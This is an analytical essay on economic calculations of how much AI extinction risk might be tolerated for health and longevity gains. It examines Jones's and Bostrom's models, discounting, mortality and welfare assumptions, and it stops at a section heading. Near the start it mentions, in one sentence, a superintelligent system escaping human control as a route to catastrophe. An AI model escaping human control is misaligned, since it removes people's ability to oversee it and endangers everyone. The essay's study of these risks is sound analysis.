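# Life-extending and health benefits of AI in calculations of tolerable catastrophe risk

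## What a calculation of tolerable risk compares

Some economists and philosophers have calculated how large a chance of human extinction would be worth accepting in return for the benefits of advanced artificial intelligence. The result is an extinction risk cutoff, the highest one-time probability of extinction at which a given calculation still favours going ahead. If AI only makes people richer, many versions of the calculation give a cutoff of a few percent. If AI also lets people live longer, the cutoff can rise to a quarter, a half or more. Extinction takes away years of life and better medicine adds them, so the calculation can compare the two directly. Extra income first has to be converted into the same terms, and it counts for relatively little because each further dollar does less for people who are already rich.

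This raises two questions. The first is how far gains in health and survival raise the cutoff, and how much of that rise depends on assumptions that a reasonable person might reject. The second is whether a decision-maker who counts every life in the world, including the many that end early in poor countries, should accept more risk than a single country would accept for its own people. The answer to the second question also affects timing, because if safety research lowers the risk each year, whoever tolerates a higher risk can generally go ahead sooner.

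### The two futures

In one future, nobody builds advanced AI and people go on dying at something like today's rates. Disease, ageing and other causes kill about 170,000 people a day, according to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). In the other future, someone builds superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at most kinds of thinking, and with some probability everyone dies. If that does not happen, AI speeds up medicine and people live longer.

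In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones describes two ways AI might cause a catastrophe. Someone might use an AI with the skills of the best biochemists to design a virus far deadlier than smallpox, or a superintelligent system might escape human control. The hoped-for medical benefits, such as cures for cancer and heart disease, depend on the same abilities. Jones observed in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023) that AI seems most dangerous in the same circumstances in which it could do the most good.

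Bostrom objects to comparing AI development with Russian roulette, because a player who puts the gun down is safe. He thinks a closer comparison is a patient with severe heart disease who is considering bypass surgery. The operation carries a real chance of death, but refusing it means a risk of death that builds up month after month. The comparison is limited because a surgical patient chooses for one person, and other people survive if the operation fails. But its baseline is right, since nearly everyone now alive will die within a century even without AI.

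### The cutoff formula

Call the value of the future without AI V₀ and the value of the future with successful AI V₁, and count extinction as zero. If the chance of extinction is p, going ahead has an expected value of (1 − p) × V₁. That beats doing without AI as long as (1 − p) × V₁ is larger than V₀. The cutoff is the p at which the two sides are equal:

cutoff = 1 − V₀ / V₁

Suppose value is measured in years of life, and successful AI would increase a person's remaining years from 40 to 80. The cutoff is then 1 − 40/80, or 50 percent. At that risk, the person has an even chance of 80 more years or none, which averages 40, the same as without AI. At any lower risk, the person can expect more years with AI.

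Other gains, starting from the same 40 years, give these cutoffs:

| Remaining years if AI succeeds | Cutoff |
|---|---|
| 44 | 9% |
| 50 | 20% |
| 60 | 33% |
| 80 | 50% |
| 200 | 80% |
| 400 | 90% |

The first few added decades raise the cutoff the most. Going from 40 years to 80 raises it from zero to 50 percent, while going from 200 to 400 adds only ten percentage points. By this calculation, even modest medical progress that gave each person four more years would justify a 9 percent chance of killing everyone, which many readers will take as a reason to examine the assumptions closely.

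One such assumption is that the second 40 years are worth as much as the first. Bostrom concedes that few people would accept a coin flip in which heads doubles their remaining lifespan and tails kills them, even though the flip is exactly fair under the simple formula. Another assumption is that the choice is now or never, with no option of waiting until AI is safer. The formula also treats extinction as the sum of individual deaths, and many people feel that it is worse than that.

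The tolerable risk does not depend on the number of people. In the example, it is 50 percent for both 100 people and 8 billion, because a larger population has proportionally more to gain and more to lose. Jones also gets 50 percent from a different set-up, in which the number of births each year is fixed and everyone lives to the same age. Doubling that age eventually doubles the number of people alive at any time, so someone who adds up everyone's welfare, including that of future generations, and gives later years full weight would accept a risk of up to 50 percent.

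### The basic terms

The *mortality rate* is the yearly probability of dying. If it stays constant at m, life expectancy is 1/m years, so a rate of 1 percent means a life expectancy of 100 years and a rate of 0.5 percent means 200. Real mortality rates climb steeply with age, but economists often assume a constant rate because it simplifies the calculation. If each year alive is worth u, a whole remaining life is worth u/m, and the cutoff becomes 1 − m₁/m₀, where m₀ is the mortality rate without AI and m₁ is the rate with it. Halving the rate again gives a cutoff of 50 percent.

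A *discount rate* is the yearly rate at which a calculation reduces the weight of future benefits. Mortality has much the same effect, since a person who may not live to see a benefit has reason to count it for less. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), an economics paper on extinction risk, builds on an older model in which people discount the future only because they might die, which produces a steady yearly discount. The AI calculations already include mortality, so adding it to the discount rate would count it twice. Bostrom therefore uses the discount rate only for pure time preference, which means caring less about something merely because it comes later.

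Discounting matters a good deal because most of the years that AI might add are far off, while the risk comes at the start. With a discount rate of ρ, a remaining life is worth u/(m + ρ). In the earlier example of 40-year and 80-year lives, with mortality rates of 2.5 and 1.25 percent, discounting at 3 percent a year lowers the cutoff from 50 percent to about 23 percent.

A *planner* is an imagined decision-maker who chooses for a whole population, usually by adding up everyone's welfare. A national planner counts the people of one country and a global planner counts everyone. Neither is a prediction of what a government would do. The formula does not depend on population size, so counting more people does not in itself give a global planner a higher cutoff. The two planners can disagree only if people abroad stand to gain more or less from AI, relative to what they would lose, than people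 at home do.

The *value of a statistical life* is what people pay for small cuts in their risk of death, scaled up to one death avoided. If 1,000 people would each pay $10,000 to remove a 1-in-1,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent, on average, one death. Jones notes that US government agencies use values of about that size or higher. A value of $10 million implies that an average American would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1 percent risk of death, which is more than a year's economic output per person. Spreading $10 million over the 40 years that a 40-year-old might have left gives $250,000 a year. In the 2023 paper, Jones compares this with average yearly consumption of around $40,000 and concludes that Americans value a year of life at about six times what they consume in a year.

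A calculation purely in years does not need such prices. If AI changes incomes as well as lifespans, the calculation needs them to convert between the two. But the prices come from choices about small risks, and the risk of extinction may be large.

### Where the idea came from

In *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending* (2007), Robert Hall and Charles Jones built on research from the 1960s and 1970s into what people will pay to reduce their risk of death. They used it to explain why health care's share of US resources rose from 5.2 percent in 1950 to 15.4 percent in 2000, a period when life expectancy at birth rose from 68.2 to 76.9 years. They argued that this spending, which many people saw as waste, could be a sensible response to growing rich. A third car adds little to a year of life, while an extra year gives a person more time to enjoy everything else. They projected that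 the best share of resources to spend on health would probably pass 30 percent by the middle of this century.

Hall and Jones's basic model values a life at its expected length times the value of each year, an assumption carried over into the AI calculations. Hall and Jones also considered a version in which extra years lose value as lives grow longer, and their explanation of health spending still held. The extinction cutoff depends more heavily on this assumption. If the value of a life grew only with the square root of its length, doubling everyone's remaining years would justify an extinction risk of up to 29 percent instead of 50 percent.

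*Life and Growth* (Jones 2016) applied the same reasoning to technologies that can kill. It began from a "Russian roulette" theory of growth, in which nearly all new ideas make people better off but occasionally one causes mass death. The argument at this stage supported caution, because as people grow richer, the value of staying alive may rise faster than consumption, and a society may then do best to give up some growth for safety.

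The 2023 paper added AI to the calculation. Jones first modelled an AI that raises economic growth to 10 percent a year and carries a yearly risk of extinction, which Jones set at 1 and 2 percent, calling the values "completely made up". The second model solved for the highest risk worth taking instead of assuming a risk. It also allowed AI to lower mortality, so the value placed on staying alive could count in AI's favour. In one central case, halving the mortality rate raised the cutoff from about 5 percent to 29 percent. In slides for a 2025 talk, Jones gave the reason: "Each person dies from cancer or dies from A.I." Jones revised the second model in April 2024, according to the revision history on Jones's list of papers, and the published version, *The AI Dilemma* (2024), appeared in *American Economic Review: Insights* that December.

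In a 2026 working paper, Bostrom leaves out most of the economics and asks what would be best for people alive today. This is a person-affecting view, which counts only effects on particular people and not the creation of future people. Bostrom took the opposite view in a 2003 paper, which concluded that even very long delays to technology could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely, because so many future lives were at stake. Counting only existing people and assuming that AI would end ageing, Bostrom now calculates a cutoff of about 97 percent in the simplest case.

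### Cutoffs and estimates of the actual risk

A cutoff of 97 percent or 29 percent does not measure how likely AI is to kill everyone. Estimates of that likelihood differ widely. AI Impacts reports in an *FAQ* on its surveys of AI researchers that the median respondent in 2023 put the chance of extinction or something similarly bad at 5 percent, or 10 percent on one version of the question. In September 2026 a senior researcher at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" above 10 percent (CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, 2026).

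Someone who accepts a cutoff of 29 percent and believes the risk is 10 percent should prefer building AI to never building it. Someone who accepts the same cutoff but believes the risk is 50 percent should prefer never building it. The calculation cannot determine which of them is right about the risk. Jones cautions that the results are neither predictions nor prescriptions, according to *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from SIEPR, the Stanford institute where Jones is a senior fellow. Bostrom likewise says that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. Even a risk well below the cutoff shows only that building AI now is better than never building it, and waiting for a safer version might be better still.

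## Why lower mortality raises the acceptable extinction risk

The jump from about 5 percent to 29 percent comes from the second of two models in Jones's November 2023 working paper. The first model leaves out health and shows how little extinction risk economic growth alone can justify. With 10 percent growth and a 1 percent risk of extinction for each year the AI runs, the planner should keep it running until v(c), the value of a year of life, equals 10, the growth rate divided by the yearly risk.

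At today's American consumption, v(c) is about 6. How long it takes to rise from 6 to 10 depends on γ, the curvature over consumption. When γ is 1, which economists call log utility, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to welfare. v(c) then rises so slowly that consumption has to grow 55-fold before the planner stops, which takes 40 years and carries a total extinction risk of one in three. When γ is 2, v(c) reaches 10 once consumption has risen by 57 percent, so the planner stops after four and a half years, with a total risk of 4 percent. If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1, the planner stops at a v(c) of 5, which is below today's American level, so the planner never turns the AI on.

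### The welfare formula

In the second model, the planner makes a single choice between adopting AI and never adopting it. Jones adds up the welfare of everyone alive at each moment, now and in the future:

U = ∫₀^∞ e^(−ρt) × N(t) × u(c(t)) dt

Here N(t) is the population at time t, c(t) is consumption per person, u is the welfare one person gets from a year at that level of consumption, and ρ is the discount rate. Population grows at the birth rate b minus the mortality rate m, and consumption grows at rate g. All these rates stay constant forever.

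For u, the model uses a standard form that economists call constant relative risk aversion, or CRRA, plus a constant ū:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1 − γ)

The constant ū is necessary because the model sets the welfare of the dead at zero. When γ is above 1, the second term is negative, so without ū the living would have lower welfare than the dead. Jones chooses ū so that v(c) equals 6 at today's consumption. If today's consumption is set to 1 and γ is 2, ū is 7.

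With constant rates, the integral has an exact solution. Leaving out the size of today's population, which multiplies every term and later cancels, the solution is:

U(g, m) = ū / (ρ − b + m) − [1 / (γ − 1)] × 1 / [ρ − b + m + (γ − 1)g]

The first term is the welfare people would have if everyone were infinitely rich from the start, and the second subtracts the shortfall from that ideal. Faster growth can shrink the shortfall but cannot change the first term, which is much larger. Lower mortality raises the first term directly.

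Extinction either happens at the moment of adoption or does not happen at all, so the simple formula from before still applies, with U as the value of each future:

cutoff = 1 − U(g₀, m₀) / U(g₁, m₁)

Here 0 marks the growth and mortality rates without AI and 1 marks the rates with it.

### Why consumption has a ceiling

With γ at 2, the welfare from a year of life is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's level. Welfare is 6 at today's consumption, 6.5 if consumption doubles, and 6.9 if it rises tenfold. It can't exceed 7 however high consumption goes, so a year of unlimited wealth is worth only a sixth more than a year of ordinary American life. With γ at 3, the limit is 6.5, and unlimited wealth adds only 8 percent.

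The value of extra years has no such ceiling, because the model adds them up one at a time. Apart from discounting, a person's 150th year counts for as much as the 50th at the same level of consumption. The result depends heavily on this assumption, which Hall and Jones had made earlier in their basic model of health spending.

The case of γ = 2 is easy to check by hand. Jones assumes that ρ − b is 1 percent and that, without AI, consumption grows 2 percent a year and mortality is 1 percent. Successful AI raises growth to 10 percent, and in the more hopeful version it also cuts mortality to 0.5 percent.

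| Future | Welfare at the ceiling | Shortfall | Total | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 7 / 0.02 = 350 | 1 / 0.04 = 25 | 325 | |
| 10% growth only | 7 / 0.02 = 350 | 1 / 0.12 = 8.3 | 341.7 | 4.9% |
| Halved mortality only | 7 / 0.015 = 466.7 | 1 / 0.035 = 28.6 | 438.1 | 25.8% |
| Both | 7 / 0.015 = 466.7 | 1 / 0.115 = 8.7 | 458.0 | 29.0% |

The third row is not in Jones's paper but is calculated from its published formula, for an AI that halves mortality and does not raise growth. That AI would justify an extinction risk of about 26 percent, and adding 10 percent growth forever raises the figure by only about three points.

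The same split appears at other values of γ. The last column of the next table is again calculated from the formula, and the other columns are Jones's results. A singularity here means that AI immediately delivers infinite consumption.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, halved mortality | Singularity | Singularity, halved mortality | Halved mortality, 2% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% | 28% |
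| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% | 26% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% | 25% |

The growth column falls from 35 percent to 2 percent, while the last column barely changes. Readers who disagree about how quickly extra money loses its value will disagree greatly about how much risk growth can justify, but they should get nearly the same answer for health.

A simple calculation shows why that answer is close to 25 percent. With mortality at 1 percent and a further 1 percent of discounting, the future is worth 1/0.02, or 50 discounted years. Halving mortality raises this to 1/0.015, or about 67. The cutoff is therefore 1 − 50/67, or 25 percent. Jones gives the same 25 percent as an example for a singularity that also doubles a 100-year life expectancy. The value placed on life makes little difference either. With γ at 2, setting v(c) at 3 or 10 instead of 6 keeps the health-only cutoff between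 25 and 27 percent.

Much smaller health gains can also justify as much risk as faster growth does. With γ at 2, the planner would accept an extinction risk of up to 5.2 percent for a cut in mortality from 1 percent to 0.9 percent on its own, slightly more than for a fivefold increase in the growth rate.

### The singularity cases

When γ is 2 or 3, infinite wealth is hardly better than 10 percent growth. For a singularity with no health gain, the cutoff simplifies to:

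cutoff = 1 / [1 + (γ − 1) × v] × 1 / [1 + (γ − 1) × g₀ / (ρ − b + m)]

With γ at 2, the first fraction is 1/7, because today's welfare of 6 is one-seventh below the ceiling. The second fraction is 1/2, because ordinary growth of 2 percent would close half that gap anyway, after the planner discounts the future. Their product is 7.1 percent. Jones told SIEPR that 10 percent growth "would be just as good as a singularity", because everyone would end up as rich as Bill Gates.

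When γ is 1 or less, welfare has no ceiling and the cutoff for a singularity is 100 percent, so any chance of survival would justify taking the risk. Jones finds this unappealing and therefore concentrates on values of γ above 1.

The evidence does not settle whether γ is above or below the dividing line at 1. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) use values from 0.7 to 2 and say that this range comfortably covers the reasonable estimates. In the blog post *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, harsimony (2024) puts the measured value at around 1.5. At that value, Jones's formula gives a cutoff of about 10 percent for growth alone and 34 percent for growth with halved mortality.

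Growiec and Prettner also provide a partial independent check, using a model in which AI takes over economic decisions and may then kill everyone, either at once or later. The model has no medical benefits, so its planner gains only from faster growth. They find that the planner would give up a lot to reduce even a small extinction risk, and might prefer to do without advanced AI if the risk cannot be brought to zero. This result reverses only if welfare has no upper limit. Both models therefore imply that growth justifies little risk when welfare has an upper limit, even though they represent extinction quite differently. Neither model tests the effect of changing that limit.

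The ceiling on utility from consumption might rise. Tom Houlden's 2024 summary of Jones's model relays Philip Trammell's objection that societies keep inventing new products, so someone with infinite wealth today can probably live better than someone with infinite wealth could have a thousand years ago. If AI's inventions raised the ceiling from 7 to 8, the cutoff for acceptable extinction risk, with 10 percent growth and γ at 2, would rise from 4.9 percent to about 17 percent. The contrast between money and years of life therefore depends on AI making people richer without giving them better things to buy, which seems doubtful for a technology that is supposed to transform science.

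### The "same units" claim

According to Jones, health has a large effect because mortality reductions are "in the same units" as existential risk, whereas extra consumption must first be converted into welfare by a function with an upper limit.

The effect is clearest in the first model. If AI brings a yearly extinction risk of δ and ordinary mortality is m, a person survives T years with probability e^(−(δ + m)T), so only the sum of δ and m affects the chance of surviving a given number of years. If AI added half a percentage point of extinction risk each year and cut yearly mortality from disease by the same amount, everyone's chances of survival would stay the same, and any growth it produced would be pure gain.

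Jones told SIEPR that the size of the effect was a surprise. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) interprets the result to mean that explosive growth outweighs extinction risk only if utility is close to logarithmic or people expect large gains in life expectancy. That is fair for the growth results, although the last column of the table suggests that growth hardly matters when gains in life expectancy are large. Jones also acknowledges that many people would not treat a 10 percent chance of extinction as equivalent to the death of 10 percent of the population, and that their view could lower the cutoffs.

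### More people as well as longer lives

The planner in this model gains from lower mortality in two ways. People who would have died live longer, and the population becomes larger. The second gain arises because Jones holds the birth rate fixed, so the number of births each year for every thousand people alive stays constant. If people live twice as long, they have twice as many children over a lifetime, and those children have more children in turn. Halving mortality from 1 percent to 0.5 percent adds half a percentage point to annual population growth, which after a century leaves the population about 65 percent larger than it would have been.

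The share of the cutoff that comes from these additional people depends on the birth rate, b. Suppose ρ is 2 percent and b is 1 percent, one of many pairs consistent with Jones's assumption that ρ − b is 1 percent. Counting only people alive today removes b from the formula and lowers the cutoff for growth with halved mortality from 29 percent to about 22 percent.

The gain from health depends on how the planner combines people's welfare, even though it hardly depends on γ. Growiec and Prettner distinguish a planner who adds up everyone's welfare from one who cares about the average welfare of the people alive at each moment. For the second planner, population drops out of Jones's integral, and the mortality rate drops out with it. Halving mortality would then not raise the cutoff, because the average person alive in any given year would be no better off. This seems a strange way to value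 medicine, and a planner who averaged over whole lives would still count the extra years.

harsimony objects to the fixed birth rate from another direction. An AI that can double lifespans and deliver infinite growth could presumably change the number of births too. The post replaces births and deaths with a single rate of population growth, which AI raises from 1 percent to 2 percent a year, and finds a cutoff of 52 percent. In that version the acceptable risk climbs in a straight line as population growth rises, so fast enough growth would justify near-certain extinction. Making additional people count for less as the population grows brings the cutoff down to 36 percent with a logarithmic scale and to 8 percent with a more steeply curved one. These are rough illustrations, and the results are sensitive to how the post scales the starting population. Still, the spread from 8 to 52 percent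 is about as wide as the one that γ produces for growth.

### Caring more about the future

People who give great weight to future generations usually want to take less extinction risk, since extinction would prevent those generations from living. Jones finds that this holds when AI brings only wealth. Lowering ρ − b from 1 percent to −0.45 percent reduces the singularity cutoff from 7.1 percent to 3.1 percent when γ is 2, and from 2.6 percent to 0.9 percent when γ is 3.

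If the singularity also halves mortality, the effect reverses. The same change in discounting, which gives more weight to the long-run future, raises the cutoff for acceptable extinction risk from 30.4 percent to 91.2 percent when γ is 2, and from 26.9 percent to 91.0 percent when γ is 3.

A negative ρ − b, here −0.45 percent, means that births add people faster than discounting reduces their weight. Without AI, mortality of 1 percent brings the overall rate to 0.55 percent, so the future is worth 1/0.0055, or about 180 discounted years. With AI, mortality of 0.5 percent brings the rate to only 0.05 percent, and the future is worth 2,000 discounted years. If Jones had lowered ρ − b slightly further, to −0.5 percent, the total with AI would have been infinite and the cutoff 100 percent. If ρ − b were zero, the future would be worth 100 years without AI and 200 with it, and the cutoff from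 health alone would be 50 percent. The cutoffs above 90 percent therefore depend on choosing a discount rate very close to the point where the value of the future becomes infinite.

They also depend on a population that grows faster forever. Jones answers this concern with the steady-state model described earlier, in which the number of births each year stays the same and doubled lifespans justify a risk of up to 50 percent. Jones takes this to mean that the fixed birth rate is not important. The model does confirm that a planner with no discounting can accept a very large risk in return for longer lives, but removing runaway population growth lowers the acceptable risk from 91 percent to 50 percent. The steady-state model also keeps some of the benefit of a larger population, since twice as many people are alive at any time.

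A later version of Jones's model separates the rate at which people discount their own later years from the rate at which society discounts the welfare of later generations. If AI does not change the number of births, the social rate affects both futures equally and cancels out of the health comparison, which then depends on how people value their own lives. If they discount their own later years at 1 percent, doubling a 100-year life expectancy again justifies a risk of about 25 percent. In slides from 2025, Jones reports that risks of this size remain acceptable even when the social discount rate falls to zero. This version seems the better guide because it can give more weight to future generations without changing how people value their own old age.

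### The assumed halving of mortality

Jones argues that an AI capable of raising growth to 10 percent would surely also produce medical advances. He uses a halving of mortality as an illustration rather than a forecast, and notes that it is a large change.

The model gives everyone the same mortality rate at every age, so halving the rate doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. Real death rates among adults roughly double with every eight years of age, a pattern called Gompertz's law. Halving the death rate at every age would therefore give each adult the risk of someone about eight years younger, and would add about eight years to life. If AI added eight years to the model's 100-year life expectancy and also raised growth to 10 percent, the cutoff with γ at 2 would be about 8 percent instead of the published 29 percent. To reach 29 percent, AI would have to slow ageing itself, not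 just cure a good share of today's diseases.

The model's baseline life expectancy of 100 years is well above the 76.9 years that Americans could expect at birth in 2000, and this lowers the cutoff. A baseline of 76.9 years gives a mortality rate of about 1.3 percent. Halving that rate, with 10 percent growth and the other assumptions unchanged, gives a cutoff of about 32 percent rather than 29 percent. The same percentage fall in mortality is worth more where people die sooner, because mortality makes up a larger part of what limits the value of the future.

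Discounting limits how much lower mortality can raise the acceptable extinction risk. At a 1 percent discount rate, even an endless future is worth only 100 discounted years. If AI abolished ordinary death, the cutoff with γ at 2 and 10 percent growth would be only about 53 percent.

The 10 percent growth figure is also generous. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) argues that "weak links", the tasks that AI cannot yet do, will hold back growth until AI has automated the great majority of them. In related slides, Jones calculates that infinite software would make the United States only about 2 percent richer, because software accounts for about 2 percent of output. Simulations in those slides eventually reach double-digit growth if progress like that in computing spreads through the whole economy, but growth accelerates gradually. If AI raised growth to only 3 percent, growth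 alone would justify a risk of just 1.5 percent, but the cutoff with halved mortality would still be about 27 percent.

A delay in the health gains matters more. In the model, mortality falls as soon as the planner adopts AI, but drugs need trials, factories and doctors, any of which could be a weak link. Jones warns that weak links may slow the benefits of AI while speeding up the risks, since damage to one link can break the whole chain. With γ at 2 and immediate 10 percent growth, the cutoff would fall from 29 percent to about 23 percent if the extinction risk came at once but mortality halved only after 20 years.

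## Counting only the people alive today

In Jones's model, halving the mortality rate doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. Bostrom assumes that AI would end ageing, and counts only the effects on people alive today. He leaves out both the future people whom extinction would prevent from being born and the extra people who would be born because of longer lives. In the simplest version of his model, the only choice is whether to launch superintelligence immediately or never.

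Without superintelligence, the average person has 40 years left. Bostrom gets this number by subtracting the median age of the world's population, a little over 30, from global life expectancy at birth, about 73, and rounding. With superintelligence, rejuvenation medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That risk is 0.05 to 0.08 percent a year, mostly from accidents and other external causes. A constant 0.07 percent gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years, so the cutoff is 1 − 40/1,400, or 97 percent.

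The general formula also allows for a change in the quality of life:

cutoff = 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

As before, m₀ and m₁ are the mortality rates without and with AI. The new terms, q₀ and q₁, are the value of a year of life before and after. Bostrom works out the cutoff for a 1,400-year life and for a more modest case in which AI adds only 20 years, perhaps because it fails to stop ageing:

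| Remaining years with AI | Same quality of life | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 60 | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

In the 60-year case, the cutoff depends heavily on the quality weight, and there is little evidence for a large weight. In Jones's model with γ at 2, even unlimited wealth makes a year of life only a sixth better, which would give a cutoff of 43 percent, compared with 67 percent if quality doubles. Bostrom cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. Those patients valued a year in their current condition at eleven-twelfths or more of a healthy year, so perfect health would raise their quality weight by at most 9 percent. Bostrom expects AI to bring much more than good health, but nobody has lived that kind of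 life, so a doubling is a guess.

The 97 percent figure is much less sensitive to its inputs. If people had 50 years left instead of 40, it would fall only to 96 percent. Bostrom told readers on LessWrong, an online forum where AI risk is a frequent topic, that he chose the 1,400 years "somewhat arbitrarily". He used the number to show that launching could raise life expectancy even at a high risk, because some opponents of AI had suggested otherwise. He also considers 1,400 years conservative, since AI might prevent accidents, infections and suicides as well.

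The baseline is more doubtful, because "never" in this model means that medicine never ends ageing by any other route. If ordinary research had a one-in-ten chance of ending ageing in time for everyone now alive, the average person would have 176 years to lose instead of 40, and the cutoff would be 87 percent.

### The surgery analogy

The model quantifies Bostrom's comparison with bypass surgery, in which the patient might live only several more months without the operation. The right choice depends on the patient's tolerance for risk, how much they care about later years, and whether a more skilful surgeon might soon be available. Bostrom thinks each factor has a parallel in the decision about AI.

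But this patient is far sicker than the average person. Someone with six months to live could accept a 95 percent risk of death without lowering their life expectancy if successful surgery would give them ten years. Someone with 40 years left would need an operation that gave 800 years to justify the same risk. The analogy therefore depends on the assumption that AI would end ageing. If AI added 20 years, a better comparison would be offering a healthy person in their thirties an operation that kills a third of patients and gives the rest 20 more years, which few surgeons would do.

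Individuals also differ widely from the average. If AI added 20 years to every life, the cutoff would be 67 percent for someone with 10 years left and 22 percent for a child with 70. Bostrom acknowledges this conflict and says that old or sick people should generally prefer an earlier launch than young, healthy people.

### Discounting the later centuries

Nearly all of the 1,400 years lie in the distant future, so even modest discounting takes away most of their value. With a discount rate of ρ, the cutoff becomes:

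cutoff = 1 − (m₁ + ρ) / (m₀ + ρ)

At a 3 percent discount rate, which Bostrom treats as medium, the cutoff falls from 97 percent to about 44 percent. This figure is calculated from Bostrom's formulas and does not appear in the paper, but it fits the published results. In Bostrom's model, with 3 percent discounting and no prospect of making AI safer, launching is better at a 20 percent risk and never launching is better at 50 percent. The low rate of 1.5 percent gives a cutoff of 61 percent, and the high rate of 5 percent gives 32 percent.

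At a 3 percent discount rate, a year of life a century from now counts for about a twentieth of a year today. Even an endless life is worth 33 discounted years, compared with 18 for the average person's remaining life without AI. The next table repeats the calculation for other lifespans, and its last column adds Bostrom's medium curvature over lifespan.

| Remaining years with AI | No discounting | 3% discounting | 3% discounting and curvature of 0.26 |
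|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 33% | 15% | 11% |
| 100 | 60% | 27% | 21% |
| 200 | 80% | 36% | 28% |
| 1,400 | 97% | 44% | 35% |
| Endless | 100% | 45% | 36% |

If people discount future years of life at 3 percent, an AI that lets them live 1,400 years is worth almost as much to them as one that lets them live forever. It is harder to say whether they should discount their own lives at all. Many philosophers think it irrational to care less about a year merely because it comes later. But someone who lives another 900 years might by then share few memories, friends or aims with the person who took the risk, which could be a reason to discount.

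Discounting also makes the constant mortality rate a problem. A rate of 1/40 gives the right average number of remaining years but puts too many deaths early. It implies that 2.5 percent of the world's population dies each year, or more than 500,000 people a day, about three times the 170,000 that Bostrom cites. This error does not affect the cutoff unless future years are discounted, in which case it makes life without AI look less valuable than it is. If everyone instead lived exactly 40 more years, those years would be worth 23 discounted years rather than 18, and the cutoff would be 28 percent rather than 44. Real deaths are more spread out than that, so the realistic cutoff lies between the two.

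### Curvature over lifespan

Extra years may also add less value as a life grows longer, regardless of when they come. Bostrom models this with a curvature parameter for lifespan, separate from Jones's γ for consumption. At the medium value of 0.26, a life's worth is proportional to its length raised to the power of 0.74, so doubling the length multiplies the worth by 1.67 instead of 2. Applied to discounted years, this lowers the cutoff from 44 percent to about 35 percent. Bostrom's low and high values, 0.15 and 0.35, give cutoffs of 39 and 32 percent.

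Most of this drop comes from discounting, since curvature alone would lower the cutoff only from 97 percent to 93. The paper's own results for this curvature also assume that AI makes life twice as good, which raises the cutoff from 35 percent to about 61 and more than cancels the effect of the curvature.

The estimates come from health economics. Researchers ask people to choose between lives of different lengths, or between a certain number of years and a gamble, and then fit a curve to the answers. At a curvature of 0.26, a person would find 16 certain years as good as a coin flip between 40 years and immediate death. Without curvature, the figure would be 20. Bostrom cites a 2005 study by Bleichrodt and Pinto and a 2006 study by Abellán-Perpiñán and colleagues. The 2006 study found that a power curve predicted people's answers best.

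These studies concern ordinary lifespans, and nobody has data on how people value years of life after age 200. Two curves that agree over 40 years can differ widely over 1,400. If an exponential curve has the same relative curvature at 40 years as Bostrom's power curve, it gives an undiscounted cutoff of 77 percent instead of 93 percent. Bostrom does test an exponential curve, but he matches it to the power curve at the value of life after AI instead of at an ordinary lifespan. This makes the exponential curve almost straight over the range that matters, so the test does little to show how far the estimates can be extrapolated.

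A curvature of 0.26 looks low even over ordinary lifespans. Someone with this curvature would accept any risk of death below 40 percent in return for doubling their remaining life, and it is hard to believe that many people would. If a person would accept at most 10 percent, the power curve that fits this choice gives a cutoff of 42 percent for a 1,400-year life without discounting, and between 8 and 9 percent with discounting.

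People might refuse such a gamble because they picture the extra years as years of frailty. Bostrom makes this point against the "full cup" view, which holds that life much beyond 70 adds little. Old age now often brings pain, loneliness and dependence, but AI might restore youth. This is a good reason to think people would value healthy extra years more than their present choices suggest, though the cutoff depends on how much more, which is unknown.

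### The same formula with a different population

Jones and Bostrom use the same form of cutoff, but Jones's planner also counts people born later. The formula shows that this difference does not explain why Bostrom's cutoff is so much higher.

If halved mortality is the only benefit, Jones's assumptions give a cutoff of about 25 percent. Replacing Jones's mortality rates with Bostrom's raises it to 69 percent, and removing the 1 percent net discount rate raises it to 97 percent. With a discount rate of 2 percent and a birth rate of 1 percent, leaving out future births lowers the cutoff from 69 to 54 percent. So the 97 percent comes from assuming that AI ends ageing and from not discounting. Other ways of counting future generations can make extinction count as much worse and lower the cutoff sharply.

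### A deal that kills most people

In a footnote, Bostrom says that the risk in the formula can also stand for the share of the population that launching AI would be expected to kill. One LessWrong reader applied this to a case in which AI would definitely kill 97 percent of people and give the other 3 percent 1,400 years each. The formula values this the same as a gamble with a 97 percent chance that everyone dies. The reader thought that most people would find the certain version reprehensible, and that anyone who cared even slightly about humanity's future should find the gamble even worse, because in the certain version the surviving 3 percent could rebuild.

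Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only that life expectancy would rise, not that a 97 percent risk is acceptable. The model ignores how gains and losses are distributed and the falling value of extra years. Bostrom added that killing a random part of the population might be morally different from allowing technology to advance, even if the results were the same. A lottery would also leave some people dead and others with very long lives, which some egalitarians would reject even if everyone had an equal chance at the start.

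The first reply is fair, but the objection also applies to the lower cutoffs. At 35 percent, the equivalent deal would kill nearly 3 billion people. The distinction between killing people and allowing them to die seems weak when a developer knowingly launches a system that might kill everyone. The gamble treats everyone equally only because failure leaves no survivors, which hardly makes it better than a disaster that some people survive.

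Averaging is a problem even if nobody dies by design. If only one person in ten received the treatment, average remaining life would still rise from 40 years to 176, and the cutoff without discounting would be 77 percent. The untreated nine-tenths of the population would bear that risk without any benefit. With 3 percent discounting, the cutoff falls to 7 percent.

### Preferences that life-years leave out

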